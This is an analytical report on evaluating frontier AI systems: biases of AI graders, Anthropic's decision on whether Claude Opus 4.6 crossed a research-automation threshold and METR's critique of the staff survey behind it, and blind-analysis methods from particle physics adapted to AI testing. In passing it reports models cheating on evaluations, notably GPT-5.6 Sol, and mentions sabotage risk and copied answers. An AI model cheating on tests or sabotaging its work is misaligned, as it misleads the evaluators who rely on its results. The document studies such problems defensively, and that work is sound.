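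The AI graders were slightly stricter than the expert, and *SecRespond* treats this as an advantage because strict graders are less likely to overstate ability. Strictness would be a disadvantage in a test of dangerous abilities. It also varies between tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Kundu and Barbosa (2024) in which AI graders scored essays lower than people did. In the NeurIPS study, the agents' own AI reviewers were more lenient than the experts, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected more firmly. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

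*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison with human judgements, found mixed results. It tested 21 AI graders on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where a grader chooses the better of two chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably does not explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if each answer were equally likely to win. The percentage excludes pairs that people called ties, and including those pairs in kappa would lower kappa further.

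The best AI graders did much better on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 there, while the weakest grader had 0.27. Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A grader that works well on one kind of task should therefore be checked again before it is used on another.

Checking that an AI grader gives the same verdict each time is not enough, because it can be consistently wrong. Two of the graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs of answers repeatedly. But they favoured answers in one position, choosing it about 63% and 69% of the time respectively, when an unbiased grader would have chosen it 50% of the time. A grader that sees one answer at a time can't have this bias, but it could make some other mistake just as consistently.

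Many AI graders also favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used programming tests and simple writing instructions that software can check, so they knew when a grader was wrong. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass failing work if the work was its own. It was also the most accurate grader there, at 97%, so the ratio describes a small number of errors. The bias mattered more on the medical benchmark HealthBench, which has more subjective criteria, and moved models' scores by up to 10 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar preference among all the AI graders it tested on medical questions, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of it.

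A grader that favours its own model makes that model look more dangerous in a test of dangerous abilities, which leads to false alarms, but safer in a test of behaviour, such as whether its answers are honest or harmless. Pombal and colleagues found that criteria that deduct points for a fault were especially vulnerable to self-preference, and tests of bad behaviour rely on such criteria.

Using several AI graders from different companies reduces the bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains. The graders may also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites evidence from Goel and colleagues (2025) that AI models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI graders agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on a rubric for the quality of answers. On two rubrics that were more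 subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%, and the AI graders agreed with each other more than with people. Agreement within a panel of AI graders is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right.

Agreement among human raters is a natural standard for an AI grader, but only if the grader's agreement with them is measured the same way. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that its AI grader agreed with three human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. However, it compared the AI grader with the raters' consensus, while it compared the raters with each other in pairs. A consensus is less noisy than a single rater's judgment, so the AI grader had the easier comparison.

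Experts can correct for an AI grader's errors by regrading a random sample. Suppose an AI grader passes 150 of 1,000 answers, or 15%, and the developer's threshold is 20%. Experts regrade 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures, and find 10 wrong grades in each group. The AI grader is right 90% of the time, but the estimated number of good answers is 220 (135 of the passes plus 85 of the failures), or 22%, which is above the threshold. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the experts would have to regrade more of the failures to be confident that the model is above the threshold. If they had checked only the passes, they would have lowered the score to 13.5% and missed the estimated 85 good answers among the failures.

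## Deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the research-automation threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the job of one of its junior researchers. The model had passed most of the tests that might have ruled this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five first answered that the model could already replace a junior researcher, or probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model had crossed the threshold.

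### Tests that could only rule the danger out

The *System card* for Opus 4.6 defines this threshold, which Anthropic called AI R&D-4, as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". Anthropic worried that a model with this ability could speed up AI progress until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and would have to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own.

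The word "fully" sets a high bar. Anthropic stressed that a model could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks and still be below the threshold, because the job also requires working competently over weeks. Anthropic's automated tests consisted of shorter tasks, so they could show that a model was below the threshold but not that it had crossed it.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Opus 4.6 |
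|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times | Best run 190 times, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Building a harness that improves a weaker model | 0.9 | Best run 0.975 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | Best run 5.86 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |
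| Second suite of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.612 |

Opus 4.6 missed two of these levels. It also narrowly failed a test for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.24 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified problems when Anthropic required more than 22.5. Anthropic judged that the tests were mostly saturated and no longer useful for ruling out the danger, though it could have cited all three failures as reassurance. Its reading was the more cautious one, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that faulty problems may explain the SWE-bench failure.

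The fixed cut-off in the second suite settled little. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and the older Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, both barely above a cut-off that Anthropic described as subjective. A score of 0.59 would have counted as strong evidence that the model was below the research-automation threshold, while 0.61 only meant that Anthropic had to look more closely. Anthropic had designed the test this way, so it was not changing its plan when it turned to other evidence. But under this design, Anthropic could clear a model based on a low score, or based on the survey after a high score, while no test score could place the model above the threshold.

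### The survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had a greater than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher, given up to three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would matter. It expected a model above the threshold to get "many", from most or all areas of its research. A reader could reasonably count five out of 16 (31%) as many or as few.

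Several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. Some doubted the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and others reported that it made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

The staff also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700% (eight times as much work in the same time), with a median of 100% (twice as much) and a mean of 152%. These estimates don't establish whether the model crossed the threshold, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still be directing every step. But they varied widely among colleagues using the same model, which makes a single yes-or-no count from 16 people less convincing.

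Their comments were more informative. They thought the model had enough "raw power" for much of the work, and some had seen it take less than a day, with some help, to finish a task that would take a junior researcher a week. But they said it struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work on its own, revise its plans or understand the company's priorities.

### The missing answer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment published later in February, also used the survey to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it left out the five original answers and the follow-up, which the system card had described.

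METR reviewed this part of the risk report with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as answering no, although that person had never directly said the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to discard the original answer, but not to count it as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people answered no after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

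Fifteen negative answers are almost as reassuring as 16, so this error matters more as an example of how a reassuring summary can develop. The number of negative answers rose from 11 to 15 after the follow-up, then to 16 because a missing answer was counted as negative. Anthropic left out the explanation when it shortened the account.

### How the questions could change the answers

The answer options were a more serious problem. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed the model had a 40% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement, Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result as if all 16 had believed the chance was zero.

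If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 40% chance of being above the threshold, and a model above it had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 0.4%. But Anthropic based its "very low" rating on the model's limited abilities, not on an estimate of what would happen if those abilities were greater. To support that argument, the survey needed to distinguish a 1% chance of crossing the threshold from a 40% chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

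The survey's wording may also have encouraged negative answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the introduction told employees that their answers would be a main input on whether to rule ASL-4 in or out. The main question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing a minor issue. Its effect would be hard to measure without giving some employees a neutral version, which Anthropic could do in a later survey.

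The survey asked employees to imagine "modest" improvements to the harness, but Anthropic left out the word "modest" in its public accounts. METR considered this omission minor too, but the word could have changed some answers. Anthropic reported that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with "sufficiently powerful" scaffolding. Those respondents could have answered no to the survey's question but yes to the version in the public accounts. Better scaffolding was a realistic possibility, since an experimental harness more than doubled the model's best result on the test of speeding up low-level code.

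The three-month window made the question stricter in one way, by covering what the model might soon do as well as what it could already do. But people can keep improving a harness for as long as they use a model. An improvement that took five months would not have counted, even if Anthropic was still using Opus 4.6 then.

Anthropic also changed the kind of employee it surveyed. Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models, while this one included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explained that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. The productivity estimates were lower than in the earlier surveys. A broad sample is more useful than a sample of heavy users for judging whether the model could replace researchers across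 the company, but less useful for finding the most it can do. Reporting the two groups separately would have answered both questions, though the 16 respondents were too few to divide.

Asking only the five positive respondents to reconsider could bias the count, just as repeating only alarming tests does. Employees who misread the question and wrongly answered no had no chance to correct their answers. Anthropic could have avoided this by sending the same clarification to all 16. Misreading alone would not normally lead all five to change their answers, so the larger concern is that people may give a more reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

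All 16 respondents worked for Anthropic, had a financial and professional interest in its success, and knew what the survey was for. They also knew better than any outsider what a junior researcher there does. Their bias could have raised their ratings or lowered them, since people who build a model may overestimate it. METR doubted that such respondents were well calibrated, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity.

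### What METR accepted

METR agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions but not with much of the reasoning.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields and isn't very close | Agreed | Significant issues |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Agreed | Significant issues |
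| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Agreed | Sufficient |

METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had looked for signs of acceleration and estimated that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year, but had low confidence in that estimate. METR also thought AI research was probably an early warning for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for treating it as one.

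METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and no company can have evidence from public use of a model before releasing it.

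Anthropic responded to the criticism of its summary. METR published two versions of its review, one of the original risk report and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest", so it dropped those two objections from the updated version but kept its objections to the answer options, the follow-up and the small sample. As with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer had the right to block publication. METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions.

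### The case for informed judgement

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for asking its staff. It thought that observing the model's effect on real research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks, which might saturate within months. It already relied on experts to judge biological risks. Employees who use a model every day can also notice that it misunderstands priorities or loses track of a large project, weaknesses that would not show up in a short test with a clear goal.

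Because the threshold requires a model to "fully" automate a job, Anthropic needs only to find important parts of the job that the model can't do to show that it falls short. When the company examined internal use of Opus 4.6, it found "a significant number" of real research tasks that the model failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward. This evidence is more persuasive than a count of opinions, but it would be stronger if Anthropic had published how many tasks there were, how it chose them and whether the model could have done them with a better harness.

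Anthropic also checked the judgement internally. One team evaluated the model, another criticised the first team's report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the decision. This process can catch careless reasoning, but everyone involved works for the developer. Anthropic would have done better to write down beforehand what evidence would change the decision, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for biology tests, and then use expert judgement to assess that evidence.

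### Two defaults for uncertain evidence

Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that its distance from the threshold was unclear. The verdict then depends on whether a company treats a model as below the threshold until someone shows that it has crossed, or as above it until someone rules that out.

The table applies four possible rules to the survey, first to the original answers and then to the answers after the follow-up.

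| Rule | Original answers: 5 yes, 11 no | After follow-up: 15 no, 1 unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed only if most people answer yes | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Crossed if at least a quarter answer yes | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Treat as crossed unless everyone answers no | Crossed | Crossed |
| Treat as crossed unless everyone puts the chance below 5% | Crossed | Crossed |

The follow-up changes the verdict only under the second rule. Under the last rule, the model would count as having crossed the threshold even if all 16 had initially answered no, because "<50%" doesn't show that anyone put the chance below 5%.

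The right default depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, M is the harm from missing a real crossing and F is the cost of unnecessary safeguards, the company should add the safeguards when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should apply safeguards whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 10%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the probability is above 50%. On the same evidence, a model with a 30% chance of having crossed would get safeguards only in the first case.

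Companies have sometimes defaulted to caution. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It rated the model Critical on 1 September.

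Anthropic used similar language about Opus 4.6 but reached a different formal verdict. It wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", yet it determined that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4. It still took many of the precautions. The model already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, intended to meet the other requirement. Anthropic had promised such reports for later frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5 so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement about ability. It compared this with its cautious treatment of Opus 4.

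The verdict therefore made little difference to how Anthropic protected Opus 4.6. The extra safeguard was mainly a written report. If crossing a threshold instead required months of security work or a delayed release, F would be much larger, and the company would have a stronger reason to insist on proof.

The same system card described a less cautious change in biology. Anthropic had previously considered it an important signal if experts using a model made fewer than 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, in a plan for reconstructing a virus. It lowered that limit to 1.8, saying the new figure better matched the obstacles people would face in a laboratory. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change did not affect its result. But a future model whose users averaged three errors would cross the old limit but not the new one.

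Treating every model whose risk is uncertain as dangerous has drawbacks too. Strong safeguards can block legitimate research, and nobody can rule out a rare danger. If a company gave the same warning about every model, outsiders could no longer tell which models it had good reason to fear. A cautious default therefore needs a stated probability or a list of evidence sufficient to clear a model.

### Measuring a doubling of progress

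Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is higher than AI R&D-4 and covers acceleration as well as replacement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
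- AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

The second condition addresses METR's point that progress could become dangerous before AI replaces everyone. It also doesn't require employees to imagine what a better harness might do. But Anthropic still has to choose a measure of progress, a baseline and an explanation for any change.

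Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold increase. Doubling the pace would then mean an 81-fold increase in one year (nine times nine), not an 18-fold increase. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

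The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, rose by 14 a year during its fastest such period, and now rises by 24. The new pace is 2.4 times the normal rate but only 1.7 times the fastest one, so the threshold is not met. If Anthropic decided that AI had contributed significantly during the fastest period, it would have to exclude that period. If the next fastest rate was 11 points a year, the new pace would be 2.2 times that rate and would meet the numerical part of the test.

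The choice of baseline could therefore determine whether the model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic can choose the baseline after seeing the new rate. The policy is more cautious about causes, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation. Anthropic can also act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, which matters because measuring a trend takes time.

Anthropic has so far judged its models to be below this threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) put Claude Sonnet 5 below it because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. The next month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research, was not close to replacing the company's researchers and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, these comparisons could lead it to misjudge the other two models as well.

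SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's second risk report, in August, still found no doubling of progress, but that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, described the risk rating for automated research as "low" and unchanged, but Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February.

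The August report also seems to have had less outside scrutiny when it appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review but had not done so. He also complained that the company conceded some of his objections without changing its conclusions.

METR later found a 1.9-fold speed-up in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, which is close to the twofold limit. METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy, and faster progress does not by itself show that AI caused it. But if 1.9 were the right comparison and had a standard error of 0.3, there would be about a 37% chance, without other evidence, that the true figure was above 2. A company that required proof of a doubling would then decide that the model had not crossed the threshold, while one that had to rule out a doubling would add the safeguards.

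## Blind analysis in particle physics and its use for AI evaluation

Anthropic followed up the five worrying answers in its survey of Claude Opus 4.6 but not the eleven reassuring ones. Particle physicists recognise a similar tendency in their own work to check surprising results harder than expected ones. They counter it with blind analysis, which means fixing the analysis before seeing the answer. AI evaluators already use small parts of this approach and could use more, although some of its methods work poorly for AI evaluation.

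### Why physicists hide the answer

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of stopping bias, according to Klein and Roodman (2005) in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 were about 17 km/s too low. A later review of those experiments suggested that investigators look for errors until their result is close to the accepted value, and then stop. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in their field. It doesn't require dishonesty, because an analyst has no obvious reason to keep looking for a mistake that happens to bring a result close to the accepted value.

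Klein and Roodman also collected past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, and compared them with the averages physicists accepted at the time and with modern values. They used χ² (chi-squared), which is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, with each distance measured in error bars. If the error bars were accurate and the reference value was right, χ² should have been about 83. It was 131 for the old averages and 250 for the modern values, so the measurements were closer to what physicists had expected than to the values they now accept. Klein and Roodman did not find the effect striking, and they noted that experiments sharing a faulty technique would produce the same pattern.

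Bias can also enter through cuts, the rules for which events to keep. Evaluators make a similar choice when they decide which runs to exclude. Suppose a physicist starts with 2,500 events that contain no signal and applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 872 events should remain. If the physicist adjusts each cut until it keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is three times the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so it looks like a promising signal. Klein and Roodman admit that tuning ten cuts this well would take some work or initial luck.

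### How to hide an answer

Frank Dunnington carried out one of the earliest blind analyses in physics in the early 1930s, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he asked the machinist to make close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He did all his analysis without knowing the exact angle, and measured it only when he was ready to publish.

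Later experiments needed more elaborate methods, such as the hidden signal box, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (Roodman, 2003) traces to a search for a very rare decay of a particle called the kaon. The physicists knew what energy and direction the decay products should have, so they marked out the region where a signal would appear and hid every event in it. They chose their cuts using the events outside the region and estimated how many false signals to expect inside. Then they opened the box and found it empty. If they had seen the events first, they could have found something odd about almost any of them and used that to justify excluding or keeping the event.

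A signal box doesn't suit an experiment that measures a single number from millions of events. The KTeV experiment, which measured a small difference between matter and antimatter, used a secret offset instead. Its software displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where the computer chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. The physicists could see that a correction had changed the result, but not whether it had raised or lowered it. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their uncertainties, but they kept C hidden until a week before they announced the result.

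A graph can reveal a result even when the software hides the number. The BABAR experiment compared the decay times of particles called B mesons with those of their antimatter counterparts. To hide the difference from its physicists, it reversed one of the two sets of times in its graphs and shifted both by a secret amount. In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, social psychologist Robert MacCoun and physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended blind analysis to biologists and social scientists. According to Stanford News (2015), they suggested adding random noise, adding a systematic bias, or mixing up the labels, so that analysts can't tell whether a choice helps or hurts their hypothesis.

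Physicists can also add false events to their data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada estimated the number of neutrinos from the sun by counting neutrons in a tank of heavy water. Its physicists had already published one measurement and wanted the next to be independent of it, so their software let in an unknown number of neutrons that cosmic rays had produced and removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. If the software had only added neutrons, the physicists would have known that the true count was lower than the one they saw. Their final result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million the first time.

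In September 2010, a few members of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, tested their colleagues by secretly moving the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing gravitational wave. The rest of the collaboration found the signal, spent about six months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. The exercise showed that they could recognise a real signal.

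### The Muon g-2 experiment

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe with a number called g. If the muon did not interact with short-lived particles around it, g would be exactly 2, so physicists study the anomaly, a = (g − 2)/2, which is about 0.00117. The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, predicts the anomaly very precisely, and a mismatch could indicate undiscovered particles. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a value above the prediction, and Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, built the Muon g-2 experiment to check it. Everyone on the new experiment therefore knew both the predicted value and the Brookhaven result, and might unconsciously aim for either.

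*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (Abi, Albahri et al., 2021) describes how physicists measure the muon's magnetic anomaly. Muons circle in a magnetic ring, and the direction of each muon's magnetism slowly rotates relative to its path. The physicists measure the frequency of that rotation and a second frequency that gives the strength of the magnetic field. They then calculate the anomaly from the ratio of the two frequencies and known constants.

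To calculate the rotation frequency, the physicists needed to know the speed of the clock that timed their detectors. In March 2018, two Fermilab scientists from outside the collaboration, whom Abi and colleagues name as Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, set that clock to a secret rate, as Fermilab's *Why is the Muon g-2 Experiment Shifting Time?* explains. The change could be as large as 25 parts per million (ppm) in either direction, enough to shift the calculated frequency by up to 5.7 rotations per second from its true value of about 229,081. The disputed gap between Brookhaven's result and the prediction was 2.4 ppm, or about half a rotation per second. Until Bock and Lykken revealed the rate, nobody in the collaboration could tell whether the new data supported Brookhaven's result or the prediction.

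According to *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020), the clock sat in a covered, locked crate that independent Fermilab scientists checked every week.

Several teams analysed the data separately and might have influenced one another. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) describes a further layer of secrecy to prevent this. Each team typed in a phrase, which a program converted into a secret offset of up to about 24 ppm that applied only to that team's results. When every team had finished its checks and estimated its uncertainties, they all switched to one shared offset so that they could compare answers without knowing the true value. They removed the shared offset and revealed the clock rate only after the collaboration had decided to publish. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) notes that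 the decision to reveal the clock rate had to be unanimous.

For the first result, the physicists compared eleven determinations of the rotation frequency and checked that the answer did not depend on which detectors or time periods they used. According to Gizmodo, about 170 of them then watched on a video call as someone opened the envelope containing the clock rate. For the second result, they met in Liverpool in July 2023 and entered the numbers from two sealed envelopes into a computer. One member told Wright that people had been afraid the new value would contradict their earlier one (*Mismatch with Standard-Model Predictions Reaches 5 Sigma*).

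| Result | Uncertainty | Compared with the prediction at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.46 ppm | 3.3 standard deviations higher, or 4.2 when combined with Brookhaven |
| 2023 | 0.20 ppm | About 5 standard deviations higher |
| 2025 | 0.127 ppm | In close agreement |

*Fermilab's final word on muon g-2* (CERN Courier, 2025) reports that the disagreement disappeared mainly because theorists had revised the prediction. The three measurements agreed with one another throughout. If the experimenters had judged their work by its agreement with theory, they might have spent years looking for errors that would lower their result to match a prediction that was later revised.

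The last round of analysis also turned up mistakes in the earlier results. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes three corrections, one of them for a sign error. Together they raised the first result by 0.05 ppm and the second by about 0.1 ppm, which brought both closer to the new one. The physicists settled the corrections before unblinding the new result. If they had already known it, the shift would look suspicious. The sign error had survived earlier blind analyses, which shows a limit of the method.

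One batch of data from the final years stood out from the rest. The physicists searched for a change in experimental conditions that could explain it, found none, and kept the batch, even though including it moved their result by 0.024 ppm. An AI evaluator could apply the same standard and exclude an odd batch of runs only after finding a fault.

### Errors found after unblinding

Physicists sometimes find a mistake just after unblinding, when they have already seen the answer. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives an unwritten rule that you should change nothing after unblinding unless people would think you stupid for leaving it alone. Its example of such an exception is a search for dark matter in which every candidate event turns out to have occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of a month.

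Klein and Roodman are a little more permissive. They see no reason to publish a result that everyone knows is wrong, but they want the paper to state which steps came after unblinding. If someone forgot a cut and the signal box contains obvious false signals, physicists could keep those events and accept a weaker result, or remove them and account for having done so after unblinding. Klein and Roodman recommend deciding beforehand which to do. MacCoun told Stanford News that researchers should label later analyses "post-blind" and treat them as less credible.

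*Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024), a theoretical calculation of part of the muon's anomaly, followed this practice. Two or more groups did each step with their results multiplied by a secret factor. A script then removed the factor and wrote the answer straight into the manuscript, so nobody could adjust it first. During peer review, referees questioned some of the uncertainties. The researchers increased them and disclosed in the paper that they had done so after unblinding.

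Safety evaluators could adapt the rule to the errors they most want to avoid. They have good reason to search harder for faults after a low score, but they can't do this while blind to the score. They could keep the blind result as the official one and allow later changes to raise it but not lower it. Someone who finds that a model copied its answers from the internet could still report a corrected score beside the official one and ask for a new test. This would cause some false alarms, but it would prevent anyone from lowering an alarming official score by looking for faults after seeing it.

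### Evidence that blinding changes results

The evidence for blind analysis from physics is mostly anecdotal. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes a group that claimed to have found free quarks, although in theory quarks should never appear alone. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the group had corrected its raw data and chosen which runs to accept, and suggested a blind analysis. The group never published another result on free quarks, but the signal could have disappeared for reasons other than blinding.

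Psychologists have tested blinding more directly. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair*, a summary of an article on blinding in experimental psychology, recommends blinding as an addition or alternative to preregistration. One person alters the data, and another designs the analysis using the altered version. The analyst can respond to unexpected oddities, such as a strange distribution or many missing answers, without learning which choice favours the hypothesis.

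In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) gave 120 teams the same data on religion and well-being. About half preregistered their analysis, and the rest developed it on a scrambled version of the data. The two methods took about the same time, but the blinded teams departed from their plans less often. This suggests that blinding helps people write plans they can keep to. Testing whether it also leads to more accurate conclusions would require data with a known answer.

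MacCoun has said that researchers should test blind analysis like any other treatment, to measure its benefits and drawbacks. AI evaluators are in a good position to do this because they can build a test with a known answer. They could secretly weaken a model, give its runs to blinded and unblinded analysts, and see which group detects the change more reliably.

### Blind methods for AI tests

Several evaluators have already blinded part of their work. The graders in OpenAI's 2024 biology trial could not see which answers came from people with GPT-4, and METR did not tell software maintainers who or what had written each patch. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark in their laboratory trial before they knew which participants had used AI. But no developer appears to have published a verdict on whether a model crossed a capability threshold based on a fully blind analysis, so most of what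 follows is a proposal.

| Method in physics | Version for AI tests | Bias it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels | Replace model names with codes before grading | Grading the new model more strictly than others |
| Hidden signal box | Write exclusion rules using an older model's runs | Dropping a task because the new model solved it |
| Planted events | Mix known successes into the transcripts | Overlooking successes |
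| Secret offset | Multiply a time horizon by a secret number | Stopping the checks once the estimate is low enough |

Rules based on an older model's runs work only if the new model behaves in similar ways. METR decided how to count cheating before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol cheated so often that the result depended mostly on that rule. Klein and Roodman warn of the same problem when physicists develop an analysis on one part of their data and apply it to the rest.

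A safer approach is to look openly at a small random sample of the new model's runs. LIGO tuned one of its searches on 10% of its data and then discarded that part. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that such a sample helps prevent big surprises at the unblinding. If an evaluator opened 30 of 300 runs and the model cheated in 20% of all runs, the sample would almost certainly include cheating. If the model cheated in only 2%, the sample would have a 45% chance of including an example. The evaluator would therefore still need a rule for handling surprises.

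An open sample also guards against missing something obvious. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about his team's search for a particle decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was extremely rare, so the team concentrated on removing false signals. After hearing that another laboratory had seen the decay, Richter changed a setting and found a signal that "could have been seen on the first day".

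Evaluators can plant known successes to measure how many successes graders miss. Suppose an evaluator mixes 30 plans that experts know would work with 100 plans from a new model. The graders recognise 24 of the 30 planted plans and pass 12 of the model's. If they miss the model's good plans at the same rate, and never pass a bad plan, the model probably produced about 15 good plans (12 ÷ 0.8). With only 30 planted plans, the number could reasonably be anywhere from 13 to 19. The planted plans must look like the model's own work, or the graders will treat them differently. The neutrino observatory met this requirement by using real neutrons instead of simulated ones.

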